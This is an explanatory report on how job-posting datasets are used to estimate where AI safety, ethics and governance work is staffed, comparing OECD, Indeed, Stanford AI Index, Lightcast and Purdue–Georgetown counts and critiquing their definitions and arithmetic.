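# What AI job postings reveal about where safety work is staffed

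## What a job posting can show about safety staffing

AI safety work means finding, measuring, preventing or overseeing harm from an artificial intelligence system. Much of the best-known work happens at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But many more organisations use those models than train them. A bank may build a customer-service assistant on a model it rents from a lab, and the assistant can cause harm that depends on the bank's own data, customers and rules. The bank may hire someone to look for that harm, or it may rely on whatever the lab did before release.

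Outsiders can rarely check how many people a company employs on safety, because companies seldom publish the number. They do publish job postings, which usually list a role's duties and the skills the employer wants. Economists have used large collections of these ads for years to study demand for skills. But an ad is evidence of what an employer seeks, and only indirectly of whom it employs.

### Kinds of safety work and kinds of employer

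Safety work covers several different jobs. Alignment researchers study how to make a model act as its developers intend. Safety evaluators test whether a system can cause or assist harm, or whether it acts against its instructions. Red-teamers attack or provoke a system to find its failures before others do. Safeguards engineers build guardrails, which are technical limits on what a system may take in, produce or do. Governance staff write and apply the rules an organisation uses to oversee its AI.

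A job ad that says only "evaluate model outputs" may mean quality evaluation or safety evaluation, which are easy to confuse. Quality evaluation tests whether a system does its task correctly and reliably, for example by measuring how often a support assistant quotes the wrong refund. Testing whether a customer can trick the assistant into revealing someone else's address is safety evaluation.

Safety work can also be a whole job or a small part of one. A dedicated safety role, such as red-team lead, has safety as its main purpose. An embedded safety duty is a safety task within a job that has another main purpose. For example, an ad for a software engineer might include one line about guardrails. A company with no dedicated safety roles may still have many embedded duties, which a search of job titles will miss.

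A deployer is an organisation that builds on or uses a model trained by someone else. Platform vendors sell the cloud services and toolkits that deployers build with. A deployer can also buy filters or testing tools from a vendor, so another company's employees may do some of its safety work. One company can be a lab, a vendor and a deployer at once. Google, for example, trains models, sells access to them and uses them in its own products. The European Union's AI Act requires AI literacy of organisations that deploy AI systems as well as those that provide them, according to a policy brief from the think tank interface.

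### How a posting dataset is made

Researchers who count job ads across a whole economy mostly license them from a data company. Academics most often use Lightcast, formerly Burning Glass Technologies, which describes its process in *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*.

Lightcast collects job ads with programs called spiders, which copy them from company career pages and job boards. Its list of current and past sources includes more than 220,000 sites. Because the same ad often appears on many sites, Lightcast then treats ads with matching job titles, employers and locations within a 60-day window as one posting. This removes up to 80% of the ads collected. The rule can miscount jobs. In Lightcast's own example, one job advertised every day for a year on different sites counts as six postings. Two separate red-team jobs that a lab advertises under the same title in the same city could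 well count as one.

Outsiders can't easily verify how well vendors remove duplicate ads, because most vendors treat their methods as trade secrets. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, cite the only independent comparison they know of, a 2019 University of Virginia report. In a sample, 29% of the Burning Glass records were duplicates, compared with 6% in the National Labor Exchange (NLx), a non-profit US collection that gets ads directly from employers. Even so, the two sources agreed almost perfectly on which regions had more ads, with a correlation of 0.996.

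Software then assigns each ad an employer, an occupation and skills from a fixed taxonomy, about 13 skills per ad at Lightcast. The software has to use context, since "AWS" can mean Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society. Every month, Lightcast also runs its latest software on all its old ads. When it added the skill "Generative AI Agents" in January 2025, the skill appeared in the records of earlier years too, so a count for 2023 can change long afterward.

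This step loses a good deal of information. Meisenbacher and colleagues built an open tool that matches sentences in job ads to a European skills taxonomy, and they estimated its errors, which vendors rarely publish for their own tools. About 86% of the skills it reported were correct, but it found only about 58% of the skill statements in the ads because they had set a strict threshold to keep out false matches. The resulting dataset can therefore omit a safety duty that an ad states plainly.

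Finally, someone must decide which ads count. For AI jobs, analysts usually use a "basket of skills", in which they list AI skills and count every ad that requires at least one. O'Kane, director of research at the data vendor Lightcast, describes this method in *Using Online Labor Market Data to Measure AI Impact*. *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?* (Magrini, 2025) reports that Lightcast's list has more than 350 skills. The resulting group can include both an engineer who builds a machine-learning model and, in O'Kane's example, a curriculum writer who uses ChatGPT for copyediting. It also includes AI ethics and governance in the version of the data behind Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026).

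An analyst without a taxonomy can search the text for keywords instead. O'Kane warns that this produces false positives and needs a lot of checking. The choice of keywords also limits what the search can find.

### Georgetown's classifier

A trained classifier is the main alternative to lists. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University built one to find AI development jobs, which it defines as roles that directly contribute to the technical development of AI systems. This definition includes a project manager on a technical AI team but excludes a cloud database administrator.

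*Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) uses 56,000 US job ads from Lightcast, some chosen at random from all ads and others taken from ads that mention AI or machine learning. Experts read 1,023 of them and labelled 230 as AI development. They judged whether each role directly contributes to building AI systems and whether it requires technical AI skills. A clear contribution was enough to include an ad. If the contribution was doubtful, the ad counted only when the role clearly required the skills.

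Labelling tens of thousands of ads by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers wrote more than 60 rough rules for labelling them. For example, the phrase "build machine learning pipelines" counted as a sign of AI development, and the title "attorney" counted as a sign against it. Some rules were prompts to a language model. A program weighted the rules by how much they agreed with one another and gave 50,000 ads a provisional label. The researchers then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on those labels.

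The classifier was tested on another 108 ads labelled by hand, 45 of them for AI development jobs. The reported rates imply that it found 43 of the 45 and wrongly included 7 of the other 63, so it labelled 99 of the 108 ads correctly (91.7%).

That is a good score, but it does not carry over directly to the whole labour market. In the test, the classifier wrongly included one ordinary ad in nine. At that rate, it would have flagged more than 50 million of the 484.6 million US ads from January 2010 to February 2026, but it flagged only 1.6 million. The test ads must therefore have been much harder to sort than typical ones, and the test does not measure how many of the 1.6 million are mistakes. The problem would be worse for safety jobs, which are rarer still, because even a tiny error rate on all the other ads can fill the results with false hits.

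The definition of an AI ad affected the count far more than the classifier's errors did. CSET's older method, which counted every ad in a set of relevant occupations, gave 80 million AI ads on the same data, fifty times as many as the classifier. Job titles were also a poor guide. Only 52% of ads for data scientists were for AI development, compared with 94% of ads for machine learning engineers.

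This classifier also could not be used to count safety work. Its rules would presumably include an engineer who builds guardrails but exclude a compliance officer who reviews the AI systems a bank buys, although both do safety work. It does show that a better count should be based on the duties in each ad.

### Posting share

Raw numbers of ads depend on how much an employer or an economy is hiring, so most studies report a share:

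posting share = ads in a group that mention a given duty ÷ all ads in that group

The share of ads that mention safety evaluation depends heavily on which group of ads is counted. Suppose an economy has 100,000 job ads, of which 1,000 are AI ads, and 20 of those AI ads are the only ones that mention safety evaluation. Those 20 make up 0.02% of all ads but 2% of AI ads. A lab placed 10 of the 20, and a large bank placed 5.

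| Group of ads | Mention safety evaluation | All ads in group | Posting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 20 | 100,000 | 0.02% |
| AI ads only | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| The lab, all ads | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| The lab, AI ads | 10 | 25 | 40% |
| The bank, all ads | 5 | 2,000 | 0.25% |
| The bank, AI ads | 5 | 40 | 12.5% |

Safety ads make up a share of the lab's total job ads that is 80 times the bank's, mainly because the bank also advertises for tellers and mortgage advisers. As a share of AI job ads, the lab's figure is about three times the bank's. The lab placed twice as many safety ads as the bank. All three comparisons are correct, and someone could choose among them to argue either that deployers neglect safety or that they don't.

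Safety's share of job ads can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. If the lab opens 50 sales jobs next month and its safety hiring stays the same, safety's share of its ads drops from 20% to 10%. A broader definition of an AI ad also makes the safety share smaller. The same set of safety ads would be 50 times as large a share of CSET's 1.6 million ads as of its 80 million.

### Why ads differ from staff

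One ad may stand for several vacancies or for none, as Meisenbacher and colleagues note. Workshift's *Job Postings Aren't Jobs* says some employers advertise to collect résumés for later, or have already chosen the candidate. It also says there is no known analysis of how often ads lead to successful hires.

Companies can also staff safety work without advertising, for example by moving a security engineer onto AI red-teaming or retraining their privacy lawyers. Researchers can count people using online professional profiles instead, but these have gaps too. O'Kane points out that academics, for example, often don't have one. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita estimated staff numbers from ads. For each occupation, they multiplied the share of ads that were for AI development by the number of people employed in it, which gave a total of about 519,000 AI development workers in the United States.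 This assumes that an occupation's current staff resemble its current ads, which they acknowledge nobody has tested directly for AI roles. The assumption looks doubtful for safety work, since a company that is just starting to hire for safety will have many ads and few staff.

Job ads also contain standard passages that describe the employer rather than the job. Anthropic's *Enterprise Account Executive, Tech* (2026) advertises a sales job, and all five listed responsibilities concern sales. Yet in the ad Anthropic says it wants AI to be "safe and beneficial", names "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" among the team's earlier research, and asks for applicants who feel strongly about safe development. The ad also includes a warning about fake recruiters under the heading "Your safety matters to us". A search for "safety" would count this ad several times.

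Removing the standard passages from job postings only partly helps identify safety work, because the role descriptions can also contain safety language. Anthropic's posting for *Manager, Startup Account Executive*, a job leading a sales team, includes "ensuring responsible AI deployment" in its description of the role.

The same problem occurs outside labs. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, examined the words around each mention of AI in several hundred thousand US ads from July 2024 to June 2025. Roughly a quarter of the ads had no clear theme, and most of these only named AI in phrases such as "we are an AI-first company". About another 14% referred to AI tools used in recruiting, as did 95% of the food-preparation ads that mentioned AI.

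Ads can also understate safety work by leaving it out. Magrini observes that employers may not yet know what to ask for, or may think a skill too ordinary to mention. An engineer at a deployer may spend a day a week on guardrails even though the ad asked for Python and good communication. Korn Ferry's *The Longest Job Postings on Record* quotes Indeed's finding that the average ad had 14.3% more words in 2025 than in 2021. Longer ads have room for more duties, so mentions of safety could rise somewhat without any change in the work.

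### How well ads track hiring

Job ads represent the labour market as a whole reasonably well. The usual benchmark in the United States is the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), a government survey that asks employers about vacancies and hires. Lightcast reports that its monthly ad counts have averaged 99.1% of JOLTS openings since 2013. Ads match hires less closely. Chmura's *Real-Time Labor Market Information Versus Hires* reports 34.0 million online ads and 68.9 million hires in 2018, or about one ad for every two hires. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Comparing Indeed Data with Public Employment Statistics* (2024) found that the mix of occupations in Indeed's ads was very similar to that of new hires.

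Job ads match official figures less closely in finer categories. *How well do online job postings match national sources*, an OECD comparison of Lightcast data with official vacancy figures in four countries, found much better agreement by region than by occupation or industry. Ads also overstate hiring in technical occupations, the ones most relevant to AI work. LMI on the Web's *Understanding How to Use Job Postings Better in Predicting Hiring Activity* summarises a study by the economist Marissa Hashizume, who compared 11.5 million expired NLx ads with workers' job changes in 2025. For most occupational groups, the share of ads was within two percentage points of the share of job changes, but computer and mathematical jobs made up 7% of ads and only 4% of job changes. Remote work is a likely cause, since an employer may advertise one software job in dozens of states.

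The number of hires per vacancy also varies with workplace size. Using JOLTS records from 2001 to 2006, Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger (2013) found in *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring* that workplaces with fewer than 50 employees made about 1.6 hires a month for each vacancy open at the end of the previous month, while those with more than 1,000 made 0.7. A small start-up and a large bank with the same number of openings may therefore hire different numbers of people.

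Davis and colleagues also found that workplaces with no open vacancy at the end of a month made 42% of all hires in the next. Workshift takes this as a sign that hiring depends heavily on channels other than ads. That goes a little too far, because at least part of the 42% comes from jobs that employers opened and filled between two month-end counts, and some of those jobs may have been advertised. The survey also counts a job as vacant when the employer recruits by word of mouth, so its data can't separate advertised jobs from unadvertised ones. Still, a career page with no safety jobs on the day someone looks is weak evidence that the company hires nobody for safety.

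None of these checks isolates safety work, and the biases in measuring it probably differ between labs and deployers. Online ads over-represent large firms, as Meisenbacher and colleagues note, so small deployers will be hard to detect. A lab that recruits openly for a named safety team posts ads that are easy to identify, while a deployer that assigns the same work to its existing engineers may post none. Counts of ads will therefore tend to make safety work look more concentrated in the labs than it is. Mission statements like Anthropic's add to this bias if ads are counted by keywords alone.

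## Responsible-AI terms in AI job ads: the OECD and Indeed counts

The simplest way to look for safety work in job ads is to search AI ads for a few phrases, such as "responsible AI" or "AI ethics". Employers use "responsible AI" as a broad term for the ethical, fair, safe and accountable use of AI. The two main international counts found such phrases in fewer than 1% of AI ads on average. Both counts depend heavily on which phrases the researchers chose and which ads they treated as AI ads.

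### The OECD and Lightcast counts, 2019 to 2023

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published the first large count of responsible-AI terms in AI job ads in *The human behind the machine* (2023). The report covers 14 countries from 2019 to 2022 and uses Lightcast data that Borgonovi and colleagues (2023) analysed in *Emerging trends in AI skill demand across 14 OECD countries*. They used a list of 211 AI keywords and counted an ad as an AI ad if it asked for at least one AI-specific skill or at least two that were more generic. They wanted jobs that involve developing, adapting or maintaining AI systems, so they left out skills needed only to work alongside AI.

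They searched those ads for eight phrases. Six were "ethical", "responsible" or "trustworthy" followed by "AI" or "artificial intelligence". The other two were "AI ethics" and "ethics of artificial intelligence". For countries where English is not the main language, they added similar terms in the official languages.

Responsible-AI terms were rare in AI job ads but became more common between 2019 and 2022. The share of AI ads containing them rose from 0.1% to 0.5% in the United States, from under 0.05% to 0.4% in Germany, from about 0.1% to 0.4% in the United Kingdom, and from under 0.1% to 0.3% in Spain. *OECD: AI ethics gets short shrift among employers*, a news agency story on the study carried by The Star, reports a 2022 average of 0.4% across the 14 countries.

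In New Zealand, 1.6% of AI ads contained one of the phrases, the highest share. But AI ads made up a little under 0.2% of all ads there, so only about 3 in every 100,000 ads were AI ads with one of the phrases. In the United States, where AI ads made up 0.84% of the total, the figure was about 4 in 100,000.

The OECD concluded that ethics in AI "is not yet prioritised in hiring decisions". That conclusion is stronger than the count supports, because employers can leave ethics duties out of their ads or give them to existing staff.

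Lightcast's *Few Employers Ask for “Ethical AI” Skills in Job Postings* (Bittle, 2023) drew a milder conclusion from similar data, suggesting that new concerns take time to reach job descriptions. Bittle found that 0.47% of 113,568 US AI ads in early 2023, about 530, mentioned responsible or ethical AI. The search combined "AI" or "artificial intelligence" with "ethical", "ethics", "responsible" or "trustworthy". Lightcast presumably required the terms to be close together, since so many job ads contain "responsible for" that a looser search would have matched far more than 0.47%.

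Humana, a US health insurer, posted the most such ads in the first half of 2023, followed by technology and professional services firms. Bittle noted that consultancies such as PricewaterhouseCoopers and Deloitte often hire early for new skills because they explain new fields to their clients. Humana deploys AI, and consultancies largely serve companies that deploy it, so even in 2023 explicit hiring for responsible AI reached well beyond the frontier labs. With only 530 ads in total, though, a company could top the ranking by adding one sentence about responsible AI to a few dozen ads.

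### Indeed's count to March 2025

In June 2025, Indeed Hiring Lab published a larger comparison of ads in 22 countries. The researchers searched ads containing general AI keywords, such as "artificial intelligence" and "natural language processing", for terms including "responsible AI", "ethical AI", "AI ethics", "AI governance" and "AI safety". They drew these terms from public bodies such as UNESCO and the OECD, and from language common in AI ads. They also searched for the English terms in non-English-speaking countries, because many AI employers advertise internationally.

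On average across the 22 countries, the share of AI ads with a responsible-AI term rose from almost zero in 2019 to 0.9% in 2025, with faster growth from 2024. Over the 12 months to March 2025, the share averaged 1.7% in the Netherlands, 1.2% in the United Kingdom, 1.16% in Canada and 1% in the United States. Luxembourg, Switzerland and Belgium also ranked high, while Japan, Mexico and Brazil fell below the cross-country average. Singapore, India, Spain and Poland had many AI ads but relatively few that mentioned responsible AI. China is missing because Indeed does not operate there.

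In the United States, Indeed found responsible-AI terms in 3.5% of AI ads for legal jobs, 2.3% in banking and finance, 2.3% in research and development, and 1.7% in education. Technical occupations had lower shares. Indeed attributes the higher shares to the strict rules about harm that those fields already have. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise documents must still meet professional standards, and a bank that uses it to assess credit must treat applicants fairly.

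These shares, however, do not show which occupations have the most ads mentioning responsible AI. Suppose employers post 1,000 AI ads for lawyers and 50,000 for software engineers. If 3.5% of the legal ads and 0.7% of the engineering ads mention responsible AI, engineers have ten times as many such ads (350 against 35), even though the legal share is five times as large.

The legal and financial figures also don't show what the person hired would do. An ad that mentions "responsible AI" could be for a lawyer who reviews AI products before launch, which is safety work, or for one who only has to follow the firm's policy on using chatbots.

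### Does regulation predict the share?

If employers mention responsible AI because the law pushes them to, the share of AI ads that mention it should be higher in countries with stricter AI laws. Indeed tested this by comparing each country's share with its score for the strength of its AI laws in Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool.

Indeed found no correlation between a country's regulation and its share of AI job ads with responsible-AI terms. The Netherlands, Switzerland and Sweden had high shares despite limited regulation by this measure. The United Kingdom had stricter regulation and a share of 1.2%, which Indeed describes as middling although it was above the average. The researchers also tested other indicators from the same tool separately, and neither the laws a country had passed nor its legislative proceedings predicted the share.

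Indeed suggests that reputation may explain the pattern better. Companies may mention responsible AI to improve their image with applicants, customers and the public. Multinational companies may also publish much the same ad in every country, whatever the local law requires.

The null result is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because it covers only 22 countries. With a sample that small, a correlation must reach about 0.42 in either direction to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If the true correlation were 0.3, the test would miss it about three times in four. The data therefore make a strong link between national laws and job ads unlikely, but a moderate one is still quite possible.

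The measure of regulation is also a problem. A score based on national legislation could easily rate the Netherlands and Sweden as lightly regulated, even though the EU's AI Act applies to companies in both countries. Most of the Act's obligations also had not taken effect by March 2025, when Indeed's data end.

Ads from multinational companies make the effect of regulation even harder to detect by comparing countries. Suppose an American software company adds "responsible AI" to its job template because it sells to European customers and expects questions from European regulators. If it uses that template in Dallas, Toronto and Amsterdam, European law has caused the change in all three places, but a comparison between countries would show no effect. Uniform ads, which Indeed offers as an alternative explanation to regulation, could just as well be how one region's regulation spreads to others.

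Countries also differ in their mix of jobs. Luxembourg and Switzerland have large financial sectors, and in the United States, finance ads mentioned responsible AI more than twice as often as AI ads in general did. Indeed found that changes in the occupational mix over time had not produced the overall rise, but that does not show whether the mix explains the gaps between countries.

The reputation explanation is plausible, but Indeed did not measure reputation, and the explanation rests on the failure of another one. More recent ads suggest that employers do have regulators in mind. *The hottest new job pays over $200k to stop AI* (Royle, 2026) reported an analysis by Ladders, a US site for high-paying jobs, of ads that asked for AI ethics. "Governance" appeared in 36% of the text around those mentions and "compliance" in 32%, compared with 13% for "bias" and 8% for "fairness". Marc Cenedella,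 who founded Ladders, said employers present the work as managing risk and satisfying regulators.

A better test would follow the same employers over time. If a new law covered banks but not retailers, researchers could check whether banks' ads changed more than retailers' ads after the law passed. Comparing each bank with its own earlier ads would remove the lasting differences between countries that confound Indeed's test.

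### The AI Index figures for 2025

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), has the most recent full-year figures for the United States. It uses Lightcast's skills taxonomy instead of a search for phrases. In 2025, 2.56% of US job ads listed at least one AI skill. The state figures add up to about 994,000 such ads.

One group of skills in the taxonomy is "AI ethics, governance, and regulations". Skills from this group appeared in 0.05% of all US ads, or roughly 2% of AI ads, which is about 19,000 ads in the year. This is far more than the 530 Bittle found in early 2023, but Bittle's phrase search did not measure the same thing as the skill group. The group's name suggests policy and legal oversight more than technical work such as red-teaming.

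For the 2026 edition, Lightcast added a group of skills for agentic AI, meaning systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) reports that these skills appeared in 0.06% of US ads in 2024 and 0.23% in 2025, or nearly 90,000 ads. Employers asked for agent skills between four and five times as often as for skills in ethics and governance. Some ads may ask for both, but the gap still matters for deployers because an agent that can send emails or move money can do more harm than a chatbot that only answers questions.

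In *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs*, Hatton and Lowney found that the 1,000 largest US companies by revenue posted about 30% of the agent ads but 12% of all ads. Amazon and Microsoft were among the ten leading employers, and consultancies such as KPMG and Accenture also hired heavily. A similar breakdown of the 19,000 ethics and governance ads would help show how much of that hiring happens outside the labs.

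### Why these counts do not form one trend

The figures of 0.4% for 2022, 0.9% for 2025 and 2% in the AI Index each come from a different measure, so they don't form a single trend.

| Count | Places and period | What makes an ad an AI ad | What the researchers looked for | Share of AI ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 14 countries, 2022 | One specific or two generic AI skills | Eight phrases about ethical, responsible or trustworthy AI | 0.4% on average |
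| Bittle | United States, early 2023 | AI skills | "AI" combined with any of four words | 0.47% |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | 22 countries, year to March 2025 | General AI keywords | A longer list, including "AI governance" and "AI safety" | 0.9% on average |
| Stanford HAI | United States, 2025 | One AI skill from a list of more than 300 | Skills in ethics, governance and regulation | About 2% |

Indeed's longer list of terms would have raised its figure even if employers had changed nothing. Indeed counts an ad for an "AI governance manager", but the OECD counts it only if it also contains one of the OECD's eight phrases.

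The definition of an AI ad also matters. Lightcast reports that the share of US ads that mention AI skills grew by 72% between 2022 and 2025, to 2.5%, which implies a share of about 1.5% in 2022. The OECD, also using Lightcast data, found 0.84% for the US that year, so the change of definition nearly doubled the number of AI ads.

The definition of an AI ad especially affects which governance jobs are counted. The OECD study could exclude a bank's ad for a policy officer that mentions responsible AI, because the job requires no skill in building AI. Indeed's study could include the same ad just for containing the phrase "artificial intelligence". The AI Index counts any ad that lists an AI ethics skill as an AI ad. The OECD's figure therefore describes how often ads for people who build AI mention ethics, while the AI Index also covers ads for people hired mainly to oversee it.

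The AI Index is not strictly comparable with its earlier editions either. Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the company added 24 skills to the list for this edition. Stanford HAI warns that its counts for past years may differ from those published earlier, although it found the trends consistent.

Two narrower trends are reliable because each comes from a single method. The OECD's US share rose fivefold from 2019 to 2022, and Indeed's average rose from almost nothing to 0.9% by 2025. Employers clearly use responsible-AI terms more than they did. It is harder to tell how much more safety work they want, because some of the new mentions will be statements about company values.

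The spread of AI into ordinary jobs also lowers the share, because it adds AI ads that are unlikely to mention safety. PYMNTS's *AI Is Coming for Your Job Title* cites Indeed data showing that about 15% of marketing ads and 9% of human resources ads contained an AI term at the end of 2025.

### What a short list of phrases misses

All these counts depend on employers using particular words. An ad might seek an engineer to "attack our customer assistant, find ways to make it leak account data, and build filters to stop them". This is red-teaming and guardrail work, but the ad contains none of the OECD's eight phrases and none of the five terms that Indeed names. An ad that asks for "a passion for responsible AI" but describes no safety duty would count in both studies.

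The OECD's phrases come from corporate and public policy, so they may miss more safety ads from labs than from deployers. A lab may advertise for work on "alignment", "safeguards" or "dangerous capability evaluations" without using any of the OECD's phrases. A search for those phrases could therefore make labs look less concerned with safety than banks and consultancies. Indeed's list includes "AI safety", which should catch more of the labs' ads.

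Searching job titles would miss even more. Royle reported that only two of the 5,613 Ladders ads that asked for AI ethics had the title "AI ethicist". Cenedella said employers usually add the duty to jobs for compliance directors, risk managers and engineers. Hatton and Lowney found that a title search would also have missed nearly all of the tens of thousands of ads that mention agent skills. Indeed found similar patterns when it looked at titles as well as descriptions, but the totals could still be very different.

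Searching for more terms produces a much higher share. *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*, a study by researchers at Purdue and Georgetown universities, used broader keywords and found them in roughly 10% of AI ads. Differences in the years covered and in how AI ads were selected may explain part of the gap with the OECD's figure, but with estimates ranging from 0.4% to 10%, any single percentage is weak evidence of how common these terms are.

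### Growth figures for 2026

Most of the figures for 2026 are growth rates, but Ladders also published counts. In the first eight and a half months of the year, it found 2,529 ads for jobs that paid at least $100,000 and required AI ethics experience, 36% more than in the same period of 2025. AI ethics ads from finance and insurance employers rose by 134, from 104 to 238, and Moody's, Citi and Deutsche Bank posted the most. Part of the growth in finance may reflect more AI hiring, since AI's share of all US finance and insurance ads had already grown by 63% between 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

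LinkedIn has reported faster growth. Its chief executive, Daniel Shapero, told the company's Talent Connect conference that ads for AI safety jobs had risen by 91% in 12 months, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* ("Companies sharply increase hiring of AI safety specialists", 2026). The article doesn't give the number of ads. It describes AI safety as a wide field, from technical researchers to policy specialists, and its examples of well-paid jobs include child-safety roles at Anthropic and Google.

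A rise of 91% could mean that 100 ads became 191 or that 10,000 became 19,100. Two labs expanding their safety teams in the same year could account for most of the increase if the base was small, while thousands of deployers may have started to hire if it was large. Relabelling could also contribute, since a company may now advertise a content-moderation job as AI safety. In an extreme case of growth from a small base, the AI Index reports that US ads asking for "context engineering", the skill of choosing what information to give a model, grew by 7,711% in a year, from 9 to 703.

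LinkedIn said in August 2026 that US AI job ads had roughly doubled since 2023, which is about 26% a year if spread evenly over about three years. If AI ads had grown by 26% in the year when safety ads grew by 91%, safety's share of them would have risen by about half. But other AI categories have also grown fast. Rijo (2026), in *LinkedIn members with AI literacy skills 78% more likely to be hired*, reports a rise of about 65% a year for ads that require AI literacy. InternetUA lists LinkedIn figures showing increases of 169% for AI forensic analysts and 226% for forward-deployed AI experts, who help customers install AI in their own systems. The latter increase is considerably larger than the 91% for safety ads.

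LinkedIn publishes counts for other AI jobs. CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says* reports 639,000 AI-related US ads between 2023 and 2025, of which 75,000 were for AI engineers. A similar count of AI safety ads, broken down by employer, would show whether the 91% came from a few labs or from the companies that use their models.

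## A wider list of skills: the Purdue and Georgetown study

The 10% estimate comes from *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* (2025), which Wiese, Rathinam and colleagues describe as the first large-scale analysis of employers' demand for these skills. They searched 4,457,851 US ads for AI jobs from Lightcast's data for many more terms than the OECD or Indeed had used. The data run from 2018 to the end of 2023, so they cover only about a year after ChatGPT's release and miss the 2025 surge in ads for agent skills.

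### How the researchers chose the ads

The researchers first used 72 keywords to pick out AI ads. These included machine learning and computer vision, but also looser terms such as automation, data mining and DevOps (a set of practices for releasing and running software). The search found an average of about 743,000 AI ads a year. Lightcast had about 39 million US ads for 2023, so if other years were similar, roughly 2% of all ads counted as AI ads. The OECD's stricter definition gave 0.84% for 2022.

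They then searched the AI ads for 30 ethics keywords and 58 governance keywords. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to suggest terms, added others from earlier research, and revised the lists over several rounds with expert review. They give fairness, transparency, privacy and bias as examples of ethics terms, and compliance, risk management, policy development, oversight and stakeholder engagement as examples of governance terms. Their contract with Lightcast prevents them from publishing the final lists, so outsiders can't repeat the search or see how many ads each term added.

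Every keyword also had to be a skill in Lightcast's taxonomy, so the researchers were counting the skill labels that Lightcast's software had attached to each ad. An ad for a red-teamer would count only if the software gave it a label on one of the lists.

The published method doesn't require the ethics or governance skill to concern AI. Suppose a bank advertises for an analyst to predict loan defaults with machine learning, and requires experience in risk management. The ad lists an AI skill and a governance skill, so it could count as an AI governance ad. But the risk here is that borrowers won't repay, and the analyst may never check the model for harm.

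### The rise from 6% to 10%

Wiese and colleagues report that the share of AI job ads featuring ethics and governance skills rose from around 6% in 2018 to around 10% in 2023. They used the same keywords for every year, so a change of definition did not cause the increase.

The number of AI ads nearly doubled between 2018 and 2022, then fell almost to its 2018 level in 2023, after large layoffs at technology companies. Ads listing ethics and governance skills seem to have fallen less, so part of the increase in their share came from the drop in other AI ads. Since the total was about the same in 2018 and 2023, the rise in their share from 6% to 10% means that roughly two-thirds more ads listed these skills.

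The published totals don't fit the 10% figure in an obvious way:

| Ads that matched | Number, 2018–2023 | Share of the 4,457,851 AI ads |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics keywords | 388,107 | 8.7% |
| Governance keywords | 367,439 | 8.2% |
| Both | 114,913 | 2.6% |
| Either (calculated) | 640,633 | 14.4% |

The last row assumes that the ethics and governance totals each include the ads that matched both lists. This is the natural reading, because such an ad would turn up in both searches. Adding the totals would then count those ads twice, so the number that matched at least one list is 388,107 + 367,439 − 114,913 = 640,633. If the totals left out the overlap, the number would be 870,459, or 19.5% of AI ads.

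The yearly share that rose from about 6% to about 10% most likely describes each list on its own, with each reaching around 10% in 2023. This fits the averages for the whole period, which were 8.7% for the ethics list and 8.2% for the governance list. The 10% is probably not the share of ads that matched either list, because that averaged 14.4%, and an average can't be higher than every yearly figure. It can't be the share that matched both lists, which averaged only 2.6%. If the overlap in 2023 was the same as in the full period, about 17% of ads would have matched at least one list that year.

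The study also reports that employers post more than 100,000 such ads a year, which agrees with the calculated total of about 107,000.

These figures show that employers asked for skills on these lists more often, both in absolute numbers and relative to other AI skills, but not how many of the jobs were mainly about ethics or governance. Wiese and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate specialists from people who do a little of this work, and note that most of the jobs would not have titles such as "AI Ethics Manager". Most of the jobs they counted therefore include this work, at most, as one part of a broader role.

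### The location quotient

The researchers also wanted to know which skills set these jobs apart. They used the location quotient (LQ), a measure that economists developed to compare how concentrated an industry is in one region with how concentrated it is in a larger area. Here it compares a skill's share of ethics ads with its share of all ads:

LQ = (k ÷ n) ÷ (P ÷ N)

In this formula, k is the number of AI ethics ads that ask for the skill, and n is the total number of AI ethics ads. P is the number of ads of any kind that ask for the skill, and N is the total number of ads. In the example from *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*, a skill appears in 4% of AI ethics ads and 1% of all ads, so its quotient is 4. A quotient of 1 means the skill is equally common in both. The researchers made the same calculation for governance ads.

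The Purdue and Georgetown study grouped skills into Lightcast's broader subcategories. Ethics ads listed cybersecurity, scientific research, financial modelling and policy analysis unusually often, among others. The subcategories that stood out in governance ads were more about management, and included project management, business operations and human resources. Risk management and legal compliance stood out in both. The study names the leading subcategories without giving their quotients, so readers can't tell whether a subcategory was twice as common as usual or twenty times.

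Some of these results follow from how the researchers chose the ads. If "risk management" is a governance keyword, every ad found with it lists risk management, so the quotient for that skill is bound to be high.

The comparison with all US ads also makes it hard to separate ethics jobs from other AI jobs. Suppose a skill appears in 4% of AI ethics ads, 4% of all AI ads and 1% of all US ads. Its quotient is 4, even though it is no more common in AI ethics ads than in other AI ads. Using all AI ads as the comparison group would give a quotient of 1.

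The governance results also include environmental regulations and the management of environmental resources, which have little to do with overseeing AI. General keywords such as "compliance" probably matched ads for jobs that involve some AI or automation and are governed by environmental rules. Their presence is the clearest sign in the study's own results that some matches are false.

### Why the longer list finds so many more ads

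The study's 10% is about ten times Indeed's figure for the United States and twenty times the OECD's. The best comparison is with Bittle, whose 0.47% also comes from Lightcast's US ads and covers part of 2023, so differences in country, period or data supplier explain very little of the gap between these two figures.

The gap is even larger in numbers of ads. Bittle found about 530 in early 2023. If that period was one quarter, the full-year total would be around 2,100, compared with more than 100,000 a year in the Purdue and Georgetown study. Lightcast's own group of ethics and governance skills gives a count in between, about 19,000 ads in 2025, based on Stanford HAI's figures.

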